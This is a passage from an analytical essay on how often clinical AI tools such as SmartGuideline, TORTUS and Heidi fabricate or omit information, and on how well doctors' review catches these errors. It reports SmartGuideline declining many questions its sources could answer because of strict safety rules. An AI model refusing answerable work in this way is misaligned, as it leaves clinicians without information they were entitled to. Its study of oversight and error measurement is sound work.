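SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from official British guidance, shows the trade-off in a medical product. Its developer, AutoMedica, compared it with GPT-4o in early 2025 as part of the AI Airlock. Doctors questioned one system or the other without knowing which. The table includes a second test, on a later version. Where a count is zero, the upper limit comes from the rule of three.

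| System | Fabrications | 95% interval | Omissions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 0 of 333 | 0% to 0.9% | 35 of 333 | 7.4% to 14.3% |
| GPT-4o, first test | 6 of 80 | 2.8% to 15.6% | 0 of 80 | 0% to 3.7% |
| SmartGuideline, later version | 0 of 436 | 0% to 0.7% | 5 of 436 | 0.4% to 2.7% |
| GPT-4o, second test | 23 of 436 | 3.4% to 7.8% | 3 of 436 | 0.1% to 2.0% |

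In the first test, the two systems' intervals don't overlap in either column, so SmartGuideline very probably fabricated less and omitted more. The size of the difference is much less certain. With only 80 answers, GPT-4o's true rate of major fabrications could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

The number of answers is also in doubt. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives 413 SmartGuideline answers for what appears to be the same test, which would lower the omission rate to 8.5%. Since 333 and 80 add up to 413, that total may include GPT-4o's answers as well as SmartGuideline's.

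Under the scoring rule, if every other answer was right, SmartGuideline scores 0.895 and GPT-4o scores 0.925 − 0.075*L*. SmartGuideline therefore does better when *L*, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is above 0.4. If the true rates were at the ends of their intervals least favourable to SmartGuideline, *L* would have to be above about 6.5. Many doctors would probably put the harm of a misleading answer about treatment higher than that.

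The comparison still favors SmartGuideline in some ways. The questions came from the kind of official guidance that the tool searches, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, answered without access to it. A current model with access to the same documents would be a stronger competitor.

The early version omitted so much because its strict safety rules made it struggle with small differences in wording, and because it lacked data on medicines, which many of the questions were about. After AutoMedica added some of that data and developed the tool further, omissions fell from 10.5% to 1.1%, and the tool still produced no fabrications. Most of the original omissions were therefore not needed to prevent fabrication. Some gaps remained. For example, the tool could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

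GPT-4o's results in the two tests are harder to compare because the first count covers only major fabrications, while the second appears to cover all fabrications. Twelve of the 23 fabrications in the second test involved correct information that did not come from the source material.

MHRA's report gives SmartGuideline's omissions the lowest severity score, on the grounds that an answer with no content carries no clinical risk. Some participants in the MHRA workshop argued that missing information can do as much harm as a fabrication or more, especially when clinicians don't know it is missing. Each view fits a different kind of omission. A doctor who sees that SmartGuideline has declined a question can look up the answer, but a doctor who reads a note that leaves out coughed-up blood has no reason to look. Hidden omissions like this need a much higher weight, and they are the main concern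 with clinical notes.

Visible refusals can also lead to fabrications elsewhere. If doctors had asked GPT-4o every question the early version declined, and GPT-4o had fabricated at its usual rate of 7.5%, about 0.8% of all the questions would still have ended in a major fabrication, and none of these would have appeared in SmartGuideline's own figures.

### Two limits or one weighted cost

The simplest way to stop a useless tool from passing is to limit both fabrications and omissions. A hospital might allow major fabrications in at most 1% of questions and omissions in at most 5%. Based on the intervals above, the early SmartGuideline fails on omissions, GPT-4o fails on fabrications, and the later SmartGuideline passes both.

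The test for omissions should count a declined question as an omission only if the tool's sources can answer it, since declining is otherwise correct. The test should also include some questions that the sources can't answer, or a tool that never declines would look better than it is.

Paired limits have an awkward edge. A tool with 0.9% fabrications and 4.9% omissions would pass, while one with no fabrications and 5.1% omissions would fail, although most doctors would prefer the second. A single weighted cost avoids this. If *f* is the share of questions with a fabrication and *o* the share with an omission, the average score under the confidence rule is:

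1 − *o* − *f*/(1 − *t*)

Choosing a confidence threshold also sets how heavily a fabrication counts relative to an omission. At a threshold of 0.9, one fabrication counts as much as ten omissions, and at 0.99 as much as a hundred. With a weight of ten, the tool that passed loses 13.9 points per 100 questions and the one that failed loses 5.1.

The disadvantage of a weighted penalty is that a vendor could offset more fabrications with fewer omissions. A cap of 15 points would admit a tool that fabricated on 1.5% of questions, provided it never declined one it could answer. Combining the two methods would be safer, with a ceiling on fabrications that applies however useful a tool is and a weighted penalty for comparing tools below that ceiling. HSE's tolerable-risk bands have a similar structure.

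A vendor is poorly placed to choose the weight, because it doesn't know what each customer will do with the answers and may lose sales if its tool often declines. The hospital knows more about the consequences, but its patients bear much of the risk. A regulator could reasonably set the ceiling and let each hospital choose the weight with its clinicians and patients. The hospital would then need the vendor to publish both rates at several thresholds. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted manufacturers to disclose both rates and the conditions that make each kind of error more likely.

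## How much does human review reduce the fabrications that get through?

Most organisations that use AI drafts rely on a professional to read and correct each one. The hypothetical note-taking tool was in the broadly acceptable band when doctors caught 90% of its major fabrications, but not when they caught 50%. The 90% was an assumption, and when researchers planted errors in AI output to test reviewers, the reviewers mostly caught less than 90% of them.

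### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

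The doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. That average includes the three cases where the advice was sound. If they did as well as the other group on those, they were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was flawed. Even that figure probably overstates how well they catch bad advice, because about 30% of the participants never consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and so saw no bad advice.

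Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

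Bad advice can therefore leave a professional worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with the same result.

Diagnosing a patient is harder than comparing a note with a recording, and reviewers do better when finding errors is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. If the planted errors averaged 1.5, 3.5 and 6, the radiologists found at most about 87%, 77% and 70% of them. They judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. A doctor in a busy clinic might notice such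 an error and leave it in.

Results were worse in a small test of *CARE* (2026), a tool that marks possible errors in medical summaries. Without the tool, clinicians removed or rewrote only 47% of the fabricated sentences. The test had three clinicians and used benchmark documents, so the figure is rough. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that clinicians in the same study found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them, and consider that figure an optimistic upper bound.

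Evidence from other professions is less direct. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites an experiment that gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but the AI model handled badly. Consultants with the model finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or seen little reason to check carefully in a low-stakes experiment.

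*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations appeared in prominent firms' court filings as recently as April 2026, even though lawyers have a duty to check their citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) finds invented references in published science. These cases show that fabrications get past experts, but they can't be used to calculate what share experts catch, because nobody counts the fabrications that experts remove.

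### Why real catch rates may be lower

The experiments contained far more errors than there would be in a clinic. Half the recommendations in the Pakistan trial were wrong, whereas the note-taking tool puts a major fabrication in one note in a hundred. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, and they missed a smaller share as the proportion of cancerous images rose. The students were not haematologists, but researchers have found the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening.

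Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve this. A majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did, because each student was slightly more likely to miss such a cell than to catch it. A hospital with two readers would do better to let either one raise an alarm. But if both expect clean notes, they will tend to miss the same fabrications, so the earlier assumption that a second reader catches everything was very optimistic.

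A hospital with no measurements of its own could reasonably assume that its doctors catch about half of major fabrications, and then repeat its calculations assuming they catch only 20%. At 20%, the average patient's yearly risk of death from the note-taking tool would be 4 in a million, which is still in the tolerable band. The hospital would need its own evidence to claim that its doctors catch 90%.

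### What doctors' edits reveal

Some hospitals already have data on how much their doctors change AI drafts. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at a Californian health system, where 31 doctors used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, for 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing data on individual notes for only 960 of them. Doctors left 143 of those (14.9%) unedited, and the median note had 9.0% of its words changed. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors.

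The doctors signed 14.9% of the notes unchanged, but they may have reviewed those notes properly, since a doctor can read a good draft carefully and find nothing to change. The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. If the drafts in the two samples were of similar quality, the doctors must have edited many of the good ones anyway, probably for style.

Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either, because a doctor can rewrite every sentence for style and still leave a wrong dose in place. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as family doctors, although they had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated.

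The unedited notes are still worth investigating. Of the rated drafts, 5.3% contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. About eight of the 143 unedited notes would contain such an error if they were typical drafts that nobody had read, and fewer would if doctors had read every draft and corrected the errors they found. The editing percentages alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing a sample of the unedited notes with their recordings would help.

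### Better models and weaker reviewers

MHRA's report on the second phase of the AI Airlock warns that human oversight may not be a "fixed" safety control, because people may check less as a tool proves reliable. A more accurate model may therefore not bring a proportionate fall in the errors that reach patients. TORTUS, the note-taking product in the programme, achieved a precision of 98.9% in real use, and workshop delegates thought that its users might come to scrutinise it less. The programme did not measure whether this happened.

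There is some experimental evidence that people review AI recommendations less carefully when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, and judged them less accurately, than those with the worse one.

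If a model's fabrication rate falls to a fifth of its previous level but reviewers miss five times as large a share of the fabrications, the rate that gets through stays the same. The table gives the catch rate at which weaker review cancels the whole gain from a better model.

| Fabrication rate falls from 1% to | Reviewers used to catch 90% | Reviewers used to catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 0% |
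| 0.2% | 50% | Gain always remains |
| 0.1% | 0% | Gain always remains |
| 0.05% | Gain always remains | Gain always remains |

The more fabrications reviewers catch, the smaller the drop in their catch rate that would cancel the benefit of a better model. If doctors catch 90% and a new model halves the fabrication rate, a drop of ten percentage points in their catch rate cancels the improvement. If they catch only half, fewer fabrications get through with the new model unless the doctors stop catching any. These figures assume that the new model's errors are as easy to spot as the old one's. If it stopped inventing absurd doses but still invented plausible allergy lines, the catch rate would fall even if the doctors read just as carefully.

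Lijo shows that this can happen even with a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose a share *q* of drafts contain an error, and a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find one. A missed error costs *c* minutes to put right later, and one found in time costs *R* minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until its expected saving falls to one minute:

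*q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*)/*κ* = 1

Rearranging gives:

*q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*) = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

The left side is the share of all drafts that go out with an error the reviewer missed. The right side does not contain *q*, so this share stays the same however good the model is, as long as some checking is worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed one takes up ten hours. The right side is then 5/590, or 0.85%.

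| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Replacing a model that errs in 10% of drafts with one that errs in 1% saves the reviewer more than 11 minutes a draft, but just as many errors get through. The final error rate falls only when the model errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, and by then the reviewer has stopped checking.

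Doctors do not do this calculation before they sign, and the exact result depends on the assumed detection curve. The more serious problem for a hospital is that the reviewer seldom bears all the consequences of a mistake. If a missed error takes up 600 minutes but only 100 of them fall on the doctor, then under the same formula, errors get through in up to 5.6% of drafts.

Reviewers may also misjudge how often the model is wrong. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. No wrong figures got through when the reviewer's instructions gave the drafting model's true error rate. When they gave a tenth of that rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A bank that uses one model to check another could have the same problem, but the result is not evidence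 about human analysts.

Paying people to stay alert also becomes harder as the AI's errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes Bastani and Cachon's result that, when pay depends on accuracy, the payments needed to keep a reviewer working are inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. Suppose reading a note costs £3 of a doctor's time and always reveals any fabrication. The bonus for each fabrication caught would have to be at least £300 if one note in 100 contains a fabrication, and at least £3,000 if one in 1,000 does.

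### The 55-practice pilot

A dispute about a British pilot shows that organisations may know little about their own reviewers. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* reported on a panel discussion in Birmingham about a 15-month trial, begun in April 2025, of the AI scribe Heidi in 55 practices. A panel member reportedly mentioned, almost in passing, that the tool was wrong about one time in ten. Somebody then asked why this did not worry the regulator, who was in the room, and why nobody had to report errors that doctors corrected.

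The account relies on an unnamed person who attended, and the outlet later corrected a suggestion that people had walked out. Its totals of 2.8 million minutes and more than 30,000 consultations would make the average consultation about 93 minutes long, so at least one total is probably wrong, or they count different things. The account also does not define an error, so the one-in-ten figure could include spelling mistakes as well as invented doses.

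The article also uses a 10% error rate to suggest that clinicians spot nine in ten hallucinations, but the error rate doesn't measure how many errors clinicians catch. If 10% of 30,000 notes contained an error, 3,000 were flawed. Doctors who caught 90% of the flawed notes would have signed 300 of them, and doctors who caught half would have signed 1,500.

One side of the dispute saw correcting a scribe as ordinary work, like correcting dictation. The other said that when a doctor fixes an invented dose, the scribe has still failed, even though the doctor caught the error. The second view is more useful for safety, because a hospital can't learn which errors its tool makes if no one records the corrections. The Medical Republic found no breakdown of errors by type, frequency or clinical risk in the trial's public material.

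Heidi has since become the preferred supplier for a much larger programme. NHS England's *Midlands leads the way on ambient voice technology* (2026) announced a purchase covering 1,239 general practices and more than 70,000 clinicians in hospital and community trusts. It says clinicians review and validate each draft, but doesn't report how often drafts contain errors or how often clinicians catch them.

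### Making review more effective

The most direct remedy is to make errors quicker to find. A scribe could link each sentence in a note to the moment in the recording that supports it, so the doctor would see at once that nothing supports "no known drug allergies". In Lijo's model, cutting the average time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half halves the errors that get through, from 0.85% to 0.42% of drafts. Lijo has not tested this prediction on people.

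Links to sources are different from explanations of the model's reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that links do not help with omissions. For example, if a note leaves out that a patient coughed up blood, the reviewer has no link to click for it.

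Software can also flag suspicious passages. With *CARE*'s flags, clinicians corrected 56% of fabricated sentences instead of 47%, but this modest gain is uncertain because only three clinicians took part. Flagging omissions is harder. Fox and colleagues found that model judges detected missing facts little better than chance when asked a general question about a note, but did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

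But thresholds that worked on test notes failed on real scribes' output. The most sensitive method flagged 85.1% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which an earlier audit, *One note in three* (2026), had found no error. Some of those flags may have been right, since the audit could have missed omissions. Even so, doctors who see warnings on nearly half of their apparently sound notes would probably learn to ignore them.

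MHRA's report suggests review time and depth of editing as indirect signs of how carefully people check. A doctor who signs a 300-word note after five seconds has not read it, but one who leaves it open for five minutes may have been on the phone. A fall in a doctor's usual review time would justify checking a sample of that doctor's notes, but not changing the assumed catch rate without that check. If managers set a minimum review time, doctors could meet it by waiting before they sign.

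The Medical Republic proposed a button that lets a doctor report an error with one tap. It would cost little to build and would show what kinds of error a tool makes, but it wouldn't show the catch rate, because doctors can't report the errors they miss. If reports fell from 100 a month to 50, the tool might have improved, or the doctors might have stopped looking. To measure the catch rate, the hospital would also need to keep each draft with its signed version so that experts could compare them. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* says there are no established standards for audit trails of how a clinical note was produced.

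Planting errors would measure the catch rate directly and could also raise it. Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told people after each of these whether they had been right. When half of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the rare cancerous cells. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped.

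A hospital could do something similar by occasionally inserting a false line into a draft and telling the doctor afterwards. Software would have to remove the line before the note entered the patient's record, whether or not the doctor noticed it. The false lines would also need to resemble the tool's real fabrications, or doctors would learn to spot the planted ones and miss the others.

Seeding drafts with errors would greatly reduce the number that experts need to check. They would have to check 55,000 ordinary drafts to find the 550 or so fabrications needed for a precise estimate. A hospital could plant about as many errors by giving 30 doctors 18 or 19 each over a year. A smaller test would give a less precise estimate and so justify less credit. If doctors caught 45 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from 78% to 97%, and a cautious regulator would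 let the hospital claim only 78%.

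## What fabrication rate could be tolerated in medicine?

British rules for medical software set no maximum fabrication rate. The closest thing to a proposal is a threshold, suggested at the February 2025 MHRA workshop, that would be set before approval and monitored afterwards. Some participants also suggested sorting the uses of language models into three zones, but neither idea is MHRA policy.

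| Zone | Uses | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No-go | Those where an error could have severe consequences | No use without human oversight |
| Caution | Clinical notes and summaries | Close human supervision |
| Safe | Administration, help with research, patient engagement | Little risk to patients expected |

Although the zones look like HSE's three bands, they sort products by use rather than by level of risk. An accurate note-taking tool and an inaccurate one would both be in the caution zone, so each zone would still need its own limit. The name "no-go" is also misleading, since a doctor could still use a model there under supervision. Calling patient engagement safe is the oddest choice. A chatbot that reminds patients about appointments may be safe, but when one answers questions about their medicines, no doctor checks its answers.

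Setting a threshold before approval also requires somebody to approve the product. TORTUS, for example, is a Class I medical device, so its maker certified it without an outside body checking the evidence. The company points out in its chapter of the MHRA case study report that nobody independently checks how such manufacturers monitor their products either, and that no standard requires them to report a fabrication rate. The law requires a device's benefits to outweigh its foreseeable risks, but lets the manufacturer of a Class I device judge whether they do.

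Checking whether software continued to meet the threshold would be difficult too. TORTUS does not routinely keep recordings, transcripts or notes. When its software flags a poor note, a clinical administrator has at most 14 days to compare it with the transcript before the system deletes both. This protects patients' privacy, but an inspector who arrived a month later could examine only the software's own scores.

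These gaps may close. In September 2025 MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission's recommendations were due in 2026, and MHRA was still waiting for them when it updated its programme report in July. The programme report's four main recommendations concern guidance on product changes, intended purpose and diagnostic tests, and the oversight of products that fall outside device law. None of them is a numerical limit on fabrications.

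### The NHS safety standards

Two NHS standards already require a judgement about tolerable risk. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and practices that deploy it. Under each, a clinician with safety training oversees a log of what could go wrong and a written case that the software is safe enough to use.

For each hazard, the team chooses one of five levels of harm and one of five levels of likelihood, which a matrix in the guidance converts into a score from 1 to 5. A hazard that scores 1 needs no further action. A risk that scores 2 is acceptable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and one that scores 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. The team must reduce risks that score 4 or 5. The scheme is close to HSE's, except that a score of 2 calls for an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits,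 without the margin for safety that HSE's gross disproportion test adds.

The matrix could accommodate fabrications, but the guidance describes the likelihood levels in words, so a team has to decide what "very low" means for a language model. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scale and set "very low" at less than 1% and "medium" at 10% to 60%.

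Percentages like these suit a test of 25 notes but not a tool that writes a million. Even if the hypothetical note-taking tool caused 1,000 serious harms a year instead of one, including 100 deaths, the likelihood of serious harm from any one note would still be "very low".

The score also depends on whether the team considers one note or a year's use. On the scale that Asgari and colleagues used, one death is a "major" harm and several deaths are "catastrophic". If the hypothetical tool were used nationwide and caused 30 deaths a year, a team could accurately record either a very unlikely major harm per note or an almost certain catastrophic harm per year. A regulator that wanted comparable scores would have to specify the unit and attach numbers to the likelihoods, with several levels below 1%.

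### How many AI notes contain a fabrication

Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 450 notes against transcripts, mostly of mock consultations in general practice. GPT-4 wrote the notes in 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, in which the team varied its instructions. Two doctors read each note on a platform called CREOLA. They marked fabrications and omissions, and classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

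| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Omissions were nine times as common as fabrications per note. The published rates make them look only a little over twice as common because omissions are measured against the transcript, which is nearly four times as long as the note, while fabrications are measured against the note itself. Asgari and colleagues stress that 44% of fabrications were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is a good reason to take each fabrication more seriously, but the notes still contained more than three major omissions for every major fabrication.

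If no note had more than one major fabrication, 19% of the notes had one. This is a poor estimate for any real tool, because it averages over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and the 25 resulting notes contained 25 major fabrications, almost a third of all those found. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

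The same model made far fewer errors with better set-ups. Rewriting one set of instructions cut major fabrications from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another series, major omissions fell from 61 to none. The revised instructions told GPT-4 always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, but also to write "not mentioned" where the transcript had no information. Without the second instruction, the first would have encouraged GPT-4 to write a false allergy line like the one in the invented note. Changes like these cost almost nothing, so a vendor that had not tried them could hardly argue that its fabrication rate was as low as reasonably practicable.

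But the results for the best set-ups probably make them look better than they are. The team refined its instructions by testing them repeatedly on consultations from one small collection, then singled out the two best experiments, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other patients. The sample was also small. One major fabrication in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 20%. Even finding no major fabrications in 25 notes would show only that the rate was probably below 11%.

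All seven researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes TORTUS, and one was its chief executive. The doctors who marked the notes were volunteers, paid £5 a note, but the company's senior clinicians reviewed their marks and scored the severity of the errors. These ties are a reason to want someone who doesn't sell the product to run the same test, though they don't make the results wrong, and the team did publish its failures.

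#### The TORTUS filter

The company's trial in the AI Airlock tested a filter called the Shell. After TORTUS drafts a note, the Shell compares each chunk of text with the transcript and anything the clinician typed in. It removes or rewrites unsupported chunks, then checks the rewrites. The trial also tested a guardrail to stop the tool from following improper instructions, such as a request to add a diagnosis. The guardrail made no significant difference in real use, where clinicians rarely type such instructions.

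For the real-world test, the company re-ran consultations in the background, with the safety systems on and off, so the trial did not affect patients' records. The virtual test used mock consultations, each with an unsuitable instruction added. A model judge, GPT-5.2, then classified each unsupported chunk by whether it could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision.

| | Real use: off | Real use: on | Virtual: off | Virtual: on |
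|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported chunks | 3.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Unsupported chunks that could affect a decision | 2.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Notes with at least one such chunk | 39% | 20% | 56% | 10% |

In real use, the systems removed 63% of the unsupported text and 55% of the text that the judge thought could matter, and they cut the number of affected notes by 49%. A vendor would presumably quote the first figure, but the last is the most relevant to a doctor who signs whole notes. After filtering, one note in five still had a problem.

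That figure may exaggerate the danger. In two cells of each test, the share of chunks that could affect a decision is higher than the share of unsupported chunks, or almost equal to it. It can't be higher within the same set of notes, but in the real-world test the company calculated the two shares from samples of different sizes. Even so, the judge evidently considered nearly every unsupported chunk important, whereas the doctors in the CREOLA study classed only 44% of fabrications as major. The judge flagged advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. Most doctors would probably worry more about another chunk it flagged, which recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos and could steer a doctor away from the right lung disease.

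If doctors would have called 44% of the flagged chunks major, and no note had more than one, about 9% of the filtered notes would contain a major fabrication. This rough guess is far above the 1% assumed for the hypothetical tool.

#### Doctors' own ratings

The Californian pilot that Taylor describes produced a lower figure. Doctors rated 356 drafts and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. In 94.7% of the drafts, no error scored 4 or 5. This is the most favourable way to report the results. The same data could support a headline about errors in one note in three, because about a third of the drafts raised some concern.

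The 94.7% also covers every kind of error. Omissions were the most common, affecting 18% of drafts. Fabrications appeared in 11.5% of drafts, and 2.5% of drafts had a fabrication that scored 4 or 5. That 2.5% was nine drafts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

The cut-off for a major fabrication matters as much as the sample size. A false statement that a patient had diabetes scored 4, and a false statement that a patient was taking methadone scored 3. Many hospitals would call the methadone error major, because a doctor who believed it could prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs. If scores of 3 counted as major, 6.5% of drafts would contain a major fabrication.

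The survey had a separate category for things that somebody said but the tool recorded wrongly, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. These records are false, so they count as fabrications under the definition used here. Including them would raise the 2.5% to as much as 3.9%.

Doctors could report only the errors they noticed. They usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit, from memory instead of a recording. If they noticed half of the serious fabrications, the true rate would be about 5%. On the other hand, the pilot took place in the summer of 2024, and newer models may fabricate less.

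#### What these rates would mean for the hypothetical tool

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The table applies three rates to the hypothetical tool, keeping the earlier assumptions about harm and a catch rate of 90%. The last row assumes that the second reader catches everything.

| | 1% (assumed earlier) | 2.5% (Californian doctors) | 20% (TORTUS, filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|
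| Serious harms a year | 1 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Average patient's yearly risk of death | 0.5 in a million | 1.25 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Band | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Cost-to-benefit ratio of a second reader | 15 | 6 | 0.75 |

The tool would be acceptable to the average patient at any of these rates, even if doctors catch only half of the fabrications. But what the hospital must spend depends on the rate. It could probably refuse to hire second readers at 2.5%, but at 20% it would have to hire them even under an ordinary cost-benefit rule.

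The last column is almost certainly too pessimistic, because it combines a broad definition of a dangerous fabrication with a chance of harm chosen for a narrow one. If a model judge counts missing or invented safety advice as dangerous, the average flagged chunk will do less harm than a wrong dose. A hospital therefore needs to estimate the rate and the chance of harm for the same class of errors, rather than take one from a vendor's trial and the other from a study that graded errors differently.

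### Ontario's approval tests

A government that sets no minimum standard of accuracy can approve note-taking tools that fabricate information, as Ontario did. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors through a competition. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the agency's evaluators had noticed errors in the notes from most of the approved systems, including fabrications and missing information.

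*Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that, in tests using two simulated consultations, nine of the 20 vendors' systems fabricated information, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also reports fabrications for 45% of vendors, but incomplete notes or omissions for only 30%, perhaps because it used a narrower category. CP24 (2026) reports that most systems recorded the wrong drug, and that some invented referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests.

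The 45% is the share of vendors, nine of 20, whose systems fabricated something. If each system wrote two notes, between nine and 18 of the 40 notes contained a fabrication, or 23% to 45%. These rates are high for scripted conversations, which tend to be easier than real ones. But two notes are weak evidence about any one vendor. A system that fabricated in 5% of its notes would write two notes without a fabrication 90% of the time, and one that fabricated in 25% would do so 56% of the time, so the nine that failed were not necessarily worse than the 11 that passed.

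The accuracy of the notes also had little influence on the result. The auditor published the maximum scores.

| Criterion | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% |
| Privacy and legal controls | 130 | 25% |
| Security controls | 93 | 18% |
| Willingness to accept the standard contract | 53 | 10% |
| Note formats and languages | 47 | 9% |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% |
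| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% |

A vendor that scored nothing for accuracy could still have earned 96% of the points. A vendor that asked for changes to the contract could have lost more than twice as many points as one whose notes were entirely wrong. A ceiling like the one in HSE's scheme would prevent vendors from offsetting inaccurate notes with points earned elsewhere.

The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights because it considered the existing ones appropriate when combined with its mandatory requirements. It accepted minimum scores for future purchases, but in its reply it mentioned them only as a way to emphasise security and privacy, and did not commit to a minimum for accuracy.

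The auditor also wanted the software to make doctors confirm that they had read each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether this was feasible. The control would be cheap and would establish who was responsible, but a doctor can tick a box as quickly as sign a note, so it would not justify assuming a higher catch rate.

Critics of the audit objected that it was out of date. Will Falk, a consultant, said that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). According to the C.D. Howe Institute, the evaluation was more recent, and its findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Falk is probably right about newer systems, but better models don't fix a scoring system that gave accuracy very little weight. The next purchase will need a better scoring system whichever models are on sale.

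Some Ontario doctors who use these tools thought the press had focused on the wrong problem. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argued that the most significant finding was the agency's reliance on what vendors reported about themselves. The problem extends beyond Ontario. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, a 2026 article by three American researchers and two employees of the vendor Suki, notes that these tools have no standard evaluation. Buyers must trust the vendor's tests, run their own or use a university hospital's results, and most American health organisations may be unable to run their own. A limit on fabrications would be of little use to a small clinic unless someone else did the testing.

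### Should AI have to do better than doctors?

A hospital might require an AI tool to make fewer than one error per 100 notes. Doctors could reply that they couldn't promise 99% accuracy themselves, and that it would be unfair to hold the tool to a standard that no one at the hospital meets.

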